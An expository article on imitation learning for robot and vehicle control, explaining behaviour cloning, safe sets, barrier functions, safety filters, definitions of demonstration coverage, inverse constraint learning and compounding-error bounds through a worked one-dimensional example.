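# Uncovered boundary states in imitation learning and the safety margins used to handle them

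## Imitation learning, safe sets and barrier functions

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of an expert. Engineers use it for robot arms, drones and self-driving cars, mainly for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to program. An expert driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few or no examples of a car with two wheels on the verge, and the data don't determine what the learned controller will do there. But a proof that the car never leaves the road depends on what the controller does in those states. Engineers therefore use safety margins, which are strips of states, or amounts of slack in an inequality, set aside to allow for what the data leave unknown. Judging a margin requires a few ideas from machine learning and a few from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change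 over time.

### States, actions and policies

The *state* of a system is a list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines the system's future. Which numbers belong in the list depends on the purpose. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car, where position, orientation and velocity may be enough for city streets, but racing requires details of the engine, tyres and suspension. An *action* is whatever the controller feeds into the system, such as a force, a voltage or a steering command. Control engineers also call it an "input" or "control". The *dynamics* are the rule for how the state changes, given the present state and action, either continuously or step by step. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action based on the state.

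A system with a single number x for its state can already show most of the difficulties. It moves in steps:

next x = 1.2x + u, with u between −0.2 and 0.2.

With no action (u = 0), x grows by a fifth at every step. The system fails if x leaves the range from −1.5 to 1.5. An expert controls it with u = −0.7x, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2. Near zero, the next x is 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x, so x halves at each step. When x is more than about 0.29 away from zero, −0.7x falls outside the limits, and the expert pushes back with the full 0.2.

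### Behaviour cloning and its two kinds of error

A *demonstration* is an expert trajectory recorded as a sequence of states with the action the expert took in each. The expert is usually a human operator but can be an existing controller. Suppose every demonstration in the one-dimensional system starts within 0.1 of zero. Because x halves at each step, all the recorded states lie between −0.1 and 0.1. A demonstration from x = 0.1 begins with the state-action pairs (0.1, −0.07), (0.05, −0.035) and (0.025, −0.0175).

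*Behaviour cloning* fits a policy to such pairs by supervised learning, with no further contact with the expert or the environment. The engineer chooses a family of functions, often a neural network, and adjusts its parameters until the gap between predicted and demonstrated actions is small. This gap is often measured as the squared difference. Gammelli and colleagues explain that the method is attractive because engineers don't have to write a reward function, which is hard to do well, or let a half-trained robot explore by trial and error, which can be dangerous.

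Supervised learning normally assumes that the inputs a model meets in use resemble its training examples. A policy that controls a system can itself break this assumption, because its actions affect which states it reaches next. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes two errors. The *on-expert error* sums the squared differences between the policy's actions and the expert's along the expert's own trajectories. The *trajectory error* compares separate runs of the learned policy and the expert from the same starting state, and sums the squared differences between their states and between their actions. Each step contributes at most 1, so that a rare run that diverges widely does not dominate the average.

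A clone can match the expert closely on the recorded states and still drift far from the expert's path when it controls the system. Suppose it learns too weak a correction, u = −0.15x instead of the expert's u = −0.7x. On the recorded states, its action differs from the expert's by at most 0.055, and the squared differences along the demonstration from x = 0.1 add up to about 0.004, however long the recording runs. When the clone controls the system from the same start, the system follows next x = 1.05x. After 20 steps x is about 0.27, well outside the recorded range, while the expert would have brought it within a ten-millionth of zero. The squared gap between the two states at that step is about 0.07, roughly 17 times the total on-expert error.

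The survey *Physical AI* (2026) states that a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy runs by itself, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy encounters. Small errors can also compound, since each one shifts the states that follow. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that the demonstrations themselves may be faulty. In that case, even a perfect copy reproduces behaviour that the expert never intended.

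### Safe sets, invariance and certified regions

The *safe set* contains the states that meet the specified safety requirement. For the one-dimensional system, it is the range from −1.5 to 1.5. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a more complex example, a model car on a small race track. The car must stay between the track boundaries, keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 metres per second and respect a limit on its turning rate. Its acceleration cannot exceed 1 metre per second squared in either direction.

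A system that meets the requirement now may be unable to meet it later. A model car heading straight for the boundary at full speed from ten centimetres away breaks no rules, but it has less than a tenth of a second left and can barely slow down in that time. The one-dimensional system has such states too. From x = 1.1, the strongest correction leads to 1.2 × 1.1 − 0.2 = 1.12, then to 1.144. The distance from 1 grows by a fifth at each step, and x passes 1.5 on the ninth. At x = 1 the full correction exactly cancels the growth, and below 1 it exceeds the growth.

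The important property is *forward invariance*. A set is forward invariant under a policy if a system that starts inside it never leaves. A set has the weaker property of *control invariance* if some permitted choice of actions can keep the system inside, whether or not the policy makes that choice. Given the limit on u, the range from −1 to 1 is the largest control invariant range. For more complicated systems, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can compute the largest such set. For each state, it computes how close the system would come to failure under the best possible control, and it keeps the states for which that distance is not negative.

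A *certified region* is a set of states from which a proof shows that the system stays safe under a given control rule. Under the expert's rule, the range from −1 to 1 is a certified region, because the next state is never farther from zero than the current one. Between 0.29 and 1 the next state is 1.2x − 0.2, which is never larger than x. Closer to zero, x halves at each step, and the negative side mirrors the positive. The gap between 1 and 1.5 comes purely from the limit on the action, not from missing data. The demonstrations, however, span only a tenth of the range that the expert can hold. The expert would bring the system back from x = 0.9 by pushing at the limit for eleven steps before the gentler rule took over, but the demonstrations don't include any part of this recovery.

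Papers use the term "safe set" differently. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) distinguish a geometric safe set, which comes directly from the specification, from the set that their method certifies. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction but call the specified set the "constraint set" and reserve "safe set" for one in which the system can remain.

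### Nagumo's condition

Checking invariance directly would require following every trajectory forever. In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed that, for systems that move continuously, a closed set is invariant if and only if the motion at every point of its border points inward or along the border. Interior states need no check, because a continuous path cannot leave the set without first passing through the border.

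The condition is easy to compute when a smooth function h describes the set, with h positive inside, zero on the border and negative outside. If the slope of h is nonzero everywhere on the border, the motion there points inward or along the border exactly when h is not decreasing. For a system with actions, control invariance requires that each border state have at least one permitted action that keeps h from decreasing. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) recount in *Control Barrier Functions* that mathematicians and engineers rediscovered the result several times, in the 1970s and again in the 2000s.

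Nagumo's condition has since been used in imitation learning. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) constructs a region around the demonstrations of a robot arm and uses the condition to argue that a recovery controller can keep the arm inside it. The argument assumes that the arm is fully actuated, meaning roughly that it can produce whatever velocity is needed, and therefore that a suitable motion exists at every border state. Such a motion is not guaranteed for a system with tight limits on its actions, like the one-dimensional example.

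A condition that applies only at the boundary is not enough to keep a discrete-time system inside the region, because the system can jump over the boundary in one step. Suppose a policy applies the full correction at x = 1 and x = −1 and does nothing anywhere else. It acts correctly at the boundary, but from x = 0.95 the next state is 1.14, which is outside the region and unrecoverable. Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions*, therefore prove invariance for such systems from a condition that applies throughout the set.

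### Barrier functions and the safety filter

Even in continuous time, a condition on the border alone is a poor guide for a controller, which needs to know how to behave on the way there. One early remedy demanded that h never decrease anywhere in the set. That guarantees safety, but it also forbids the system ever to come closer to the border than it is now, so a car could never move from the middle of the lane towards its edge. The modern definition, which Ames and colleagues set out, is more lenient. A function h is a *barrier function* if in every state some permitted action achieves

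rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. With α(h) = 2h, for instance, h may fall at a rate of up to 1 per second where h = 0.5, up to 0.2 where h = 0.1, and not at all where h = 0. The system may approach the border, but ever more slowly, and on the border itself the inequality turns into Nagumo's condition. Outside the set, where h is negative, the right-hand side is positive and h has to rise, so a system that noise has pushed out heads back in. Ames and colleagues also report a converse: if any controller can keep a closed and bounded set invariant, then a smooth h that describes the set, with a slope that does not vanish on the border, satisfies the inequality there for some α. In that sense the definition gives nothing away.

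For systems that move in steps, a common version requires the next value of h to be at least (1 − γ)h, where 0 < γ ≤ 1, so h can lose at most a fraction γ of its value in one step. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that smaller values of γ keep the state further from the border. In the one-dimensional system, h(x) = 1 − |x| is a barrier function for every such γ. It is non-negative from −1 to 1, and at each state in that range some u within the limits keeps h from falling.

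The function h(x) = 1.5 − |x| matches the safe set exactly but fails as a certificate. At x = 1.5, even the strongest correction leads to 1.6, so no permitted action satisfies the inequality for any γ. A formula that describes the specification correctly can therefore be useless as a certificate, and detecting this requires checking the dynamics and the action limits.

A *safety filter* applies the barrier function while the system runs. When a policy proposes an action that violates the inequality, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies it. For example, if x = 0.9, then h = 0.1, and a proposed action of u = 0 would carry x to 1.08. With γ = 0.5, the next h must be at least 0.05, so the next x may be at most 0.95, and the filter substitutes u = −0.13. With γ = 1 it would substitute −0.08 and let x reach 1; with γ = 0.1 it would substitute −0.17 and stop x at 0.91. If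 the policy keeps proposing zero under γ = 0.5, x covers half of the remaining distance to 1 at each step and never crosses it. The filter does not change the expert's own actions.

Other filters leave the policy's actions unchanged until the state reaches the border of the region, then switch to a fallback controller. Wang and colleagues note that switching interferes least in principle but can produce jerky motion when the policy keeps pushing the state toward the border, whereas the nearest-action rule corrects smoothly.

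Ames and colleagues write the basic filter without action limits, so it can be solved with a formula. The filter in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) searches only among permitted actions. That search is certain to find an action only if h is a true barrier function for those limits. With h = 1.5 − |x|, it would find none at x = 1.5.

None of this needs demonstrations. The filter for the one-dimensional system works at x = 0.9, far from any recorded state, because someone knew the dynamics and could write h by hand. For most real machines, a valid h is hard to find even when the dynamics are known, so researchers such as Robey and colleagues learn it from expert data. The guarantee then depends on a learned function that a computer has checked at a finite number of points.

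### From finitely many points to a whole region

A check at individual points can be extended to all the states between them using a *Lipschitz constant*, an upper bound on how much a function's value can change per unit of distance. The expert's rule gives u = 0 at x = 0 and u = −0.07 at x = 0.1, a change of 0.07 over a distance of 0.1. It never changes faster than this, so its Lipschitz constant is 0.7. A local constant bounds the change only near a given state and can be much smaller. For example, the clipped rule is flat around x = 0.5, so its local constant there is 0.

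An *epsilon-net* of a region is a finite set of points such that every point in the region lies within epsilon of one of them. The five points −0.08, −0.04, 0, 0.04 and 0.08 form a net with epsilon = 0.02 for the demonstrated range from −0.1 to 0.1.

Suppose that a learned function has Lipschitz constant 1 and that its value is at least 0.03 at each of the five points. Any state in the demonstrated range is at most 0.02 from one of them, so the value there must be at least 0.01. Five evaluations are therefore enough to show that the function is positive at every state in that range. The same reasoning applies slightly past the data, since the value at 0.08 cannot fall to zero before x = 0.11. Beyond that point, the function could have either sign.

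## What it means for a state to be uncovered

Papers on safe control use "boundary" for several different limits. The one-dimensional system has four, and they are easy to compute on a line.

### Four borders

| Border | Position in the example | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of the safe set | 1.5 | The specification |
| Limit of the states from which the system can stay safe | 1.0 | The dynamics and the limits on the action |
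| Edge of the demonstrations | 0.1 | The expert's starting points and behaviour |
| Border of the certified region | 0.08 | The proof, including any margin |

When x is above 1, even the strongest correction cannot reduce it, so a state such as x = 1.2 meets the specification, but no action can keep it from failing later. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) describes the same situation using a toy spaceship that crashes at state 5. At state 4 the ship has not crashed, but no action can prevent the crash.

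The set that ends at 1.0 has several names. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls it the "viability kernel", and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) calls it the "maximal safe set". Everything outside it, including states that have already failed, is the "backward reachable tube" of the failure set. A wrong action can still take the system out of the kernel. At x = 0.95, only actions between −0.2 and −0.14 keep the next x at or below 1. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) therefore also defines a "viable set" of state-action pairs, which contains exactly the pairs that lead back into the kernel.

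The edge of the demonstrations depends on how engineers collected the data. If they had asked the expert to start anywhere within 0.5 of zero, the edge would be at 0.5, although the system would be the same. The value 0.08 is only an illustration and assumes that an engineer leaves a strip of 0.02 inside the edge. The range from −0.08 to 0.08 is invariant under the expert's rule because x halves at each step. The weak clone from the previous section, u = −0.15x, would move x from 0.08 to 0.084, which is outside that range.

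The four borders can come in a different order. A barrier function written by hand can certify states up to 1.0 without any demonstrations. A recording can also include states past 1.0 and still pass a check against the specification, for example if it starts at x = 1.1 and stops after eight steps.

In the example, the states between 0.1 and 1.0 are uncovered but recoverable, and those between 1.0 and 1.5 are uncovered and lost.

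### Three definitions of coverage

Under the strictest definition, a state is covered only if the expert visited exactly that state. This works on a grid with a limited number of cells, but in a continuous space it leaves almost every state uncovered. For example, the demonstration from x = 0.1 visits 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 but never 0.07.

A second definition counts a state as covered if it lies within a distance epsilon of a recorded one. Robey and colleagues define the demonstrated region this way, as a union of balls of radius epsilon around the data points. The covered region depends heavily on epsilon. With epsilon = 0.02, the demonstration that starts at 0.1 covers the states from 0.03 to 0.07 and from 0.08 to 0.12, but not 0.075. Raising epsilon to 0.025 closes the gap, but it also moves the outer edge to 0.125, past any state the expert visited.

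A state can also count as covered when its likelihood under the demonstrations exceeds some threshold. Suppose the starting points are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 and each recording contains ten states. Because x halves at each step, only starting points can lie more than 0.05 from zero, and half of them do. The outer half of the demonstrated range therefore holds 5% of the recorded states, and the density near zero is about a thousand times higher than in that outer half. A threshold that keeps the most likely 95% of the data would put the edge of the covered region at 0.05 instead of 0.1.

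The definitions disagree most on unusual cases.

In one experiment by Robey and colleagues, the expert circles the origin of a plane at radii between about 0.27 and 0.33. The middle of the ring contains no data, so it is uncovered under all three definitions. The training procedure labels points on a circle of radius 0.1 as unsafe, but the middle is well within the safe set, and this particular system drifts to the origin and rests there if the controller does nothing. According to the same paper, these false labels are unnecessary if every continuous path from the middle out of the safe set has to cross the certified ring. That argument requires continuous motion, and the engineer must know from the specification that the middle is safe.

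Suppose that only one recording in a thousand visits x = 0.9, and that it starts there. The state is covered under the exact and distance definitions, but almost any likelihood threshold would classify it as uncovered. Which classification is better depends on the purpose. A single recovery from 0.9 is good evidence that recovery is possible, but weak evidence about the right action if the expert is a person whose hand may have slipped. The recording also covers its own path unevenly, because the expert moves slowly at first, from 0.9 to 0.88 to 0.856, and later takes steps of more than 0.1. With epsilon = 0.02, the covered strip is continuous from 0.92 down to about 0.77 and then breaks into patches.

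A robot in one room may be five centimetres from a recorded position in the next. If epsilon is ten centimetres, the distance definition counts the robot's position as covered despite the wall. Robey and colleagues require the demonstrated region to lie inside the safe set. This rules out the problem if the specification includes the wall, because a ball that reaches the far side also contains part of the wall. But the dynamics can create a barrier that isn't in the specification. For example, a demonstration from x = 0.99 covers x = 1.01 when epsilon is 0.02. Both states satisfy the specification, but only the first is recoverable.

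Changing the units of measurement can change which states are covered. For example, a robot's state might consist of a position in metres and a heading in radians. With epsilon = 0.1, a recorded state covers deviations of ten centimetres or about six degrees. If an engineer switches to centimetres and leaves epsilon alone, the tolerance for position shrinks to a millimetre. Raising epsilon to 10 restores the ten centimetres but allows a heading error of 10 radians, which is more than a full turn, so a recorded state in which the robot faces along a corridor would also cover one in which it faces the wall.

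A likelihood threshold still works after a change of units, because every density changes by the same factor and the engineer can rescale the threshold to match. This fails if the new coordinates stretch some parts of the space more than others, since the densities then change by different factors. For example, if the engineer records the logarithm of the distance from zero, the new density is proportional to the old density times that distance. The new density falls towards zero as the distance does, so the states nearest zero, which are the most common in the recordings, become the least likely. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) objects more generally that the correct label for a data point should not depend on the coordinates, while a density does. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) works through a case in which a search for low-density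 points fails after such a change.

The distance definition is useful in proofs based on Lipschitz constants. But it requires choosing the coordinates and their relative weights, and the recordings alone don't determine that choice.

### Why competent experts leave the edge uncovered

An expert who corrects small deviations rarely experiences large ones. In the example, every recording spends at most one step in the outer half of the demonstrated range. A better expert would leave even fewer recorded states away from zero. If the expert returned to zero in a single step, the starting points would be the only such states.

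A barrier function particularly needs these missing data. Robey and colleagues advise that demonstrations should show how to move away from the unsafe set. In the ring experiment, they add runs that start at radius 0.47, outside the circles, and at radius 0.13, inside them, and head towards the middle of the ring. An automatic controller supplies these runs in simulation, but getting a human driver to start with two wheels on the verge is harder and more dangerous.

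Some experts go close to danger. The shortest path around an obstacle touches its corner, so an expert who minimises distance will pass as near as the rules allow. This detour is evidence of the constraint, because the expert would have gone straight without the obstacle.

### What safe demonstrations can reveal

The aim of inverse constraint learning is to infer an unknown safety rule from the behaviour of an expert who obeys it. The difficulty is that a state may be missing from the recordings because it is dangerous or because the expert had no reason to go there.

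*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that some of this ambiguity remains however much the expert demonstrates. If two experts pursue the same goal, and one must avoid failure while the other must avoid every state from which failure is inevitable, their best policies are identical, because the first expert would eventually fail after entering any of those states. In the one-dimensional system, an expert told to stay below 1.5 forever acts exactly like one told to stay below 1.0, so no number of demonstrations would show that the limit is 1.5.

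Under ideal conditions, a learner can locate the true safety boundary, which is 1.0 in the running example. The method that Qadri and colleagues analyse compares how often the expert and an unconstrained learner visit each state, and marks a state as unsafe if the learner goes there and the expert never does. For the result to be exact, the expert must visit every state from which it is possible to stay safe. The proof ensures this by assuming that the expert acts with some randomness, but Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that such full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice. With the recordings from the running example, the comparison would mark everything beyond 0.1 as unsafe, although the system can recover from anywhere up to 1.0.

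Qadri and colleagues ran an experiment with a simulated car and a round obstacle, using about 200 start-goal pairs. The unsafe sets they inferred resembled the true backward reachable tubes, and the tube was larger for a car with weaker controls. They attribute the remaining errors to limited expert coverage in parts of the state space.

Such errors matter if a certificate uses the inferred labels. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) infers a constraint in this way and uses it to label new states as safe or unsafe when training a barrier function. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) starts more cautiously, treating demonstrated states as safe and other sampled states as unlabelled. It then selects the unlabelled states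 it classifies as reliably unsafe.

A stronger assumption about the expert allows firmer conclusions. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that the learner knows the dynamics, the action limits and the cost the expert is minimising, such as path length. If the expert's path is optimal, any lower-cost path between the same endpoints that satisfies the dynamics and action limits must violate the unknown constraint. The algorithm generates these lower-cost paths and looks for unsafe sets consistent with both them and the demonstrations.

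The smallest example is a grid of 25 cells, so there are 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, possible unsafe sets. After four demonstrations, 256 (2⁸) sets still fit the safe data, because each of the eight cells that no demonstration visited could be safe or unsafe. Adding the lower-cost paths cuts the number to three. Two cells remain uncertain, and at least one of them must be unsafe, but no task yields a lower-cost path that passes through only one of them.

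Chou and colleagues prove that if the system moves at most a distance Δx per step, the learner can be certain that a state is unsafe only if it lies within Δx of the border of the unsafe set. A forbidden path shows that at least one of its states is unsafe. To be certain that a particular state is unsafe, the learner must know that all the others on the path are safe. The neighbouring states are at most Δx away, so the border must be too. If a robot moves half a metre per step around a pillar three metres across, the learner can prove that states are unsafe only within the pillar's outer half metre. In continuous time, it can do so only at the border itself.

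To avoid the pillar, the learner would only need to know its outer layer. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) proves that any unsafe path with safe endpoints has at least one state in that layer, because the system cannot jump over it. But the learner may identify only part of the layer. If the expert minimises path length, the learner can infer little from demonstrations about the long straight side of an obstacle, since a path along it is already as short as possible. Tight dynamics can prevent the learner from identifying any of the layer. In the one-dimensional system, no path that crosses 1.5 comes back, so no forbidden path reaches the expert's endpoint with a lower objective value, and the method cannot prove any state unsafe.

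Missing coverage also caused errors in a test with a simulated car, where the algorithm marked some safe cells as unsafe because lower-cost paths ran through regions that no demonstration had visited. Human demonstrations also need a margin because people don't drive optimally. For recordings from a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a path as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the human path's cost.

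Knowing the shape of a constraint helps a learner infer parts of it that the demonstrations alone don't determine. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019) recover a rectangular obstacle exactly, including its interior, from two demonstrations because the learner knows in advance that the obstacle is a rectangle. Without that assumption, the same demonstrations would be consistent with a hollow obstacle.

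Safe states are easier to identify than unsafe ones. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) notes that every safe state lies on some safe demonstration. An expert can therefore show in principle that any safe state is safe, but in practice would have to visit it.

### Why the guarantee can depend on the least covered states

The case for treating uncovered states as a serious problem has four premises.

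In a continuous system, whether the certified region is invariant depends on what happens at its border (Nagumo's condition). In a system that moves in steps, interior states matter too, but those near the border usually leave the least room for error. Suppose the certified region runs from −0.1 to 0.1. At x = 0, the action can be wrong by 0.1 before the next state falls outside. At x = 0.1, the expert's action leads to 0.05, so an outward error of more than 0.05 puts the next state outside.

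What happens at the border depends on something learned from the demonstrations when a cloned policy runs by itself, or when a safety filter's barrier function comes from data. This doesn't apply to the hand-written filter in the running example, because it uses no demonstrations.

The certified region extends exactly to the edge of the demonstrations. This design choice is understandable, because the demonstrated range is only a tenth of the recoverable range, and leaving out a strip along the edge would make the certified region even smaller.

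When the experts are competent, the edge is likely to have the least data, as the 5% figure shows. A state at the edge also has recorded neighbours on one side only. Engineers can prevent this shortage by deliberately collecting demonstrations there.

If all four hold, the proof requires the clone to be most accurate in the states where the data constrain it least. Suppose a clone copies the expert perfectly within 0.05 of zero, but beyond that pushes outward by 0.06 too much. Only 5% of the recorded states lie beyond 0.05, so its mean squared error is 0.00018, which looks excellent. But from x = 0.1 it moves to 0.11 and leaves the region in one step.

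Moving the border to 0.08 does not solve the problem, because the clone moves from x = 0.08 to 0.1, which is outside the new border. A border at 0.05 works because the clone is exact within it and x halves at each step. However, this border excludes half of the demonstrated range, and the engineer could have chosen it only by knowing where the clone's errors begin.

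## How a cloned policy reaches uncovered states and what it does there

Training compares a cloned policy with the expert only on recorded states. Policies with the same training loss can therefore behave very differently outside the demonstrated range. Small errors within that range can lead a policy outside it.

### Three clones with the same training loss

Suppose engineers fit three policies to the recordings of the one-dimensional system. All three reproduce u = −0.7x exactly for x between −0.1 and 0.1, so each has a training loss of zero. Outside that range, one still matches the expert, one keeps its output from the nearest edge of the range (−0.07 for positive x, 0.07 for negative x), and one outputs zero.

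| Behaviour beyond 0.1 | Next state from 0.12 | Next state from 0.4 | Limit of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues like the expert | 0.06 | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| Holds the edge value | 0.074 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Outputs zero | 0.144 | 0.48 | 0.1 |

When the clone that outputs zero starts from 0.12, x grows by a fifth at each step and passes 1.5 on the fourteenth. The clone that holds its edge value recovers from 0.12, but at x = 0.35 its constant push of 0.07 only just balances the growth. From 0.4, x grows slowly and the clone fails on the eighteenth step, a failure that tests run only from 0.12 would miss.

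Ordinary methods can produce all three behaviours. A straight line fitted to the data continues like the expert, because the motor's own limit clips its output. A nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the action from the closest recorded state, keeps outputting the action recorded at the edge of the data. Gaussian process regression in its usual form predicts zero far from its data, so it ends up close to the clone that outputs zero. Neither more recordings from the same range of starting points nor a held-out test set would show which behaviour is right, because their states all lie between −0.1 and 0.1.

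None of these clones would leave the demonstrated range by itself, since x halves at every step inside it. The system has to start outside the range, for example at 0.12, or be pushed out, for example by a gust of wind that adds 0.07 to the next state when x is 0.1. Real clones also make errors on the recorded states, and those errors can be enough to move the system out of the range.

### How one mistake leads to others

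*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves a bound on this effect for a task of T steps, where T is the *horizon* and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the clone picks a different action from the expert in the states the expert visits, averaged over the T steps.

To derive the bound, imagine running the clone and the expert from the same start with the same random events. Until the clone's first mistake, both are in the same state, so the clone's error rate on the demonstrations still applies. If that rate is ε₁ at step 1, ε₂ at step 2 and so on, the chance that the first mistake happens at step t is at most εₜ. After the mistake the clone may be anywhere. At worst, it pays 1 more than the expert at that step and at every later one, which makes T − t + 1 steps and never more than T. Adding up the possibilities gives

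extra cost ≤ T × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = T × Tε = T²ε.

With an error rate of one in a thousand and a horizon of 100 steps, the bound is 10. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected extra cost would be 0.1. At 1,000 steps the bound reaches 1,000, which is no better than assuming failure at every step.

The derivation assumes the worst case in every uncovered state instead of predicting what the clone does there. This is roughly right for some tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a model predicts a sequence using its previous output as input. The formula for the expected number of mistakes fits a simple task, copying the previous symbol in a string of identical symbols. A model that flips the symbol once in a thousand times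 gets every later symbol wrong until it happens to flip back. Over 100 steps, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes, nearly half of the quadratic bound and 47 times the number expected without compounding.

Ross and colleagues also prove a bound that grows only linearly, u × Tε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. But in this bound, ε is the error rate in the states that the clone itself visits, which ordinary demonstrations don't provide. Measuring it requires running the clone and asking the expert what to do in the states it reaches.

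### When a longer horizon does no extra harm

For discrete actions, such as words or chess moves, the quadratic growth can be avoided under some conditions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) credits this result to Foster, Block and Misra (2024), who showed that the horizon need not matter if the clone minimises the *log-loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the clone gives to the expert's action. Summed over an episode, this loss measures how likely the clone is to reproduce the expert's whole sequence of actions. Language models minimise the same loss when they learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

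The result requires the total cost of an episode to stay within a fixed range, whatever its length. The policy family must also contain the expert's policy, and the family's complexity must not grow with episode length.

As a simplified example of how these conditions work together, suppose there are a million deterministic candidate policies, including the expert. The engineer picks any candidate that matches every action in 2,000 demonstrations. A candidate that departs from the expert somewhere in a fraction δ of episodes matches all 2,000 demonstrations with probability (1 − δ)²⁰⁰⁰. For δ = 0.0092, this is about one in a hundred million, so the chance that any of the million candidates is this bad and still matches is about 1%. So with 99% confidence, the chosen clone departs from the expert in fewer than 1% of episodes. If the total penalty in an episode is at most 1, the clone's expected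 penalty exceeds the expert's by less than 0.01.

The calculation does not use the number of steps. Ross and Bagnell hold the error rate per step fixed as the horizon grows, but a longer demonstration also gives a wrong candidate policy more chances to disagree with the expert. The advantage of longer demonstrations disappears if the clone uses a separate rule for each step, because the number of candidates then multiplies with every step.

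The family may also fail to contain the expert, for instance because the expert sees something the clone's camera does not. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) notes that the learner may then be unable to stay on the expert's path. It proposes a condition, "reward-agnostic policy completeness", under which efficient algorithms avoid quadratic growth even if the learner cannot represent the expert.

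### Continuous actions almost never match exactly

Both results count an action as right or wrong, but a learner almost never gets a steering angle or a motor force exactly right. Simchowitz and colleagues consider functions on the interval from 0 to 1 with a Lipschitz constant of 1, where the learner observes the function without noise at n random points. The learner can get within about 1/n of the true function, but in the worst case the expected share of points where it matches exactly is zero. In the Ross and Bagnell bound this means ε = 1, however good the approximation. Rounding the actions to a grid restores exact matches but introduces a rounding error, which can also compound.

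With continuous actions, a clone's performance depends on whether the system shrinks or enlarges small errors. Suppose a clone of the one-dimensional expert learns u = −0.69x instead of −0.7x, and ignore the limit on the action. The system then follows next x = 0.51x, so the effect of any disturbance roughly halves at each step. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that such a clone's extra cost is at most a constant times its summed error on the demonstrations. The constant is about 5.5 here and does not depend on the horizon. The proof covers any cost that is between 0 and 1 at each step and has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

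This guarantee requires the system to be stable under the clone as well as under the expert, and it is not stable under the weak clone u = −0.15x. An engineer who knows the dynamics can check stability under the clone before deployment, but an engineer with only recordings may not be able to.

### Two systems with identical demonstrations

The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues concerns systems that look harmless because they have *exponential incremental input-to-state stability*. Suppose two runs of the same system differ in their starting states and actions. Each difference may contribute at most C times its size to the gap between the runs, and this bound shrinks by a factor ρ < 1 with every later step. The system must have this property both under any sequence of actions chosen without feedback (*open-loop* stability) and under the expert's control (*closed-loop* stability). The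 one-dimensional example fails the open-loop condition because x grows by a fifth when the action is zero.

The core of the proof is a pair of systems, each with its own expert. The state consists of two numbers, p and q, and the action of two numbers, u and v. With the parameter set as in the proof, the rules are:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next p | 1.25p + 0.375q + u | −0.9375p + 0.375q + u |
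| Next q | −0.375p + 0.5q + v | 0.5q + v |
| Expert's u | −1.25p − 0.375q | 0.9375p − 0.375q |
| Expert's v | 0.375p | 0 |

In both systems the expert brings p to zero in one step and halves q. If every recording starts with p = 0, then p stays at zero and both experts choose u = −0.375q and v = 0. The recordings are then identical, so no learning method can use them to determine which system produced them.

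Both systems are also stable without any action. System 1 is stable even though its coefficient of 1.25 suggests divergence, because a positive p pushes q down and a negative q pulls p back. Starting from p = 1 and q = 0, p rises to about 1.6 and then falls below 0.1 by the fortieth step.

Copying the expert removes this natural correction. To match the recordings, a clone must respond to q with u = −0.375q, which cancels the influence of q on p. If the clone also responds to p with gain a, so that u = ap − 0.375q, then each step multiplies p by 1.25 + a in System 1 and by −0.9375 + a in System 2. For p to shrink, a must lie between −2.25 and −0.25 in System 1 and between −0.0625 and 1.9375 in System 2, and these ranges do not overlap.

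The best compromise is a ≈ −0.156, which makes p grow by about 9% per step in either system, so a deviation of 0.001 becomes 0.088 after 50 steps. If the clone picks the wrong expert, p more than doubles at each step. The clone could avoid this growth by applying no control, because both systems are stable without it, but then it would not reproduce the expert's behaviour on the recorded states.

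So far p starts at zero, and a clone that has learned the right response to q would keep it there. The full construction therefore adds a source of small errors. Half of the runs start in a separate region around p = 3, where the expert's action is a complicated function of the state and brings the system exactly to zero. A clone trained on finitely many recordings gets this action slightly wrong and lands near zero, for example at p = 0.001. The expert's runs land exactly at zero and stay there, so no recording contains a correction for a small nonzero p.

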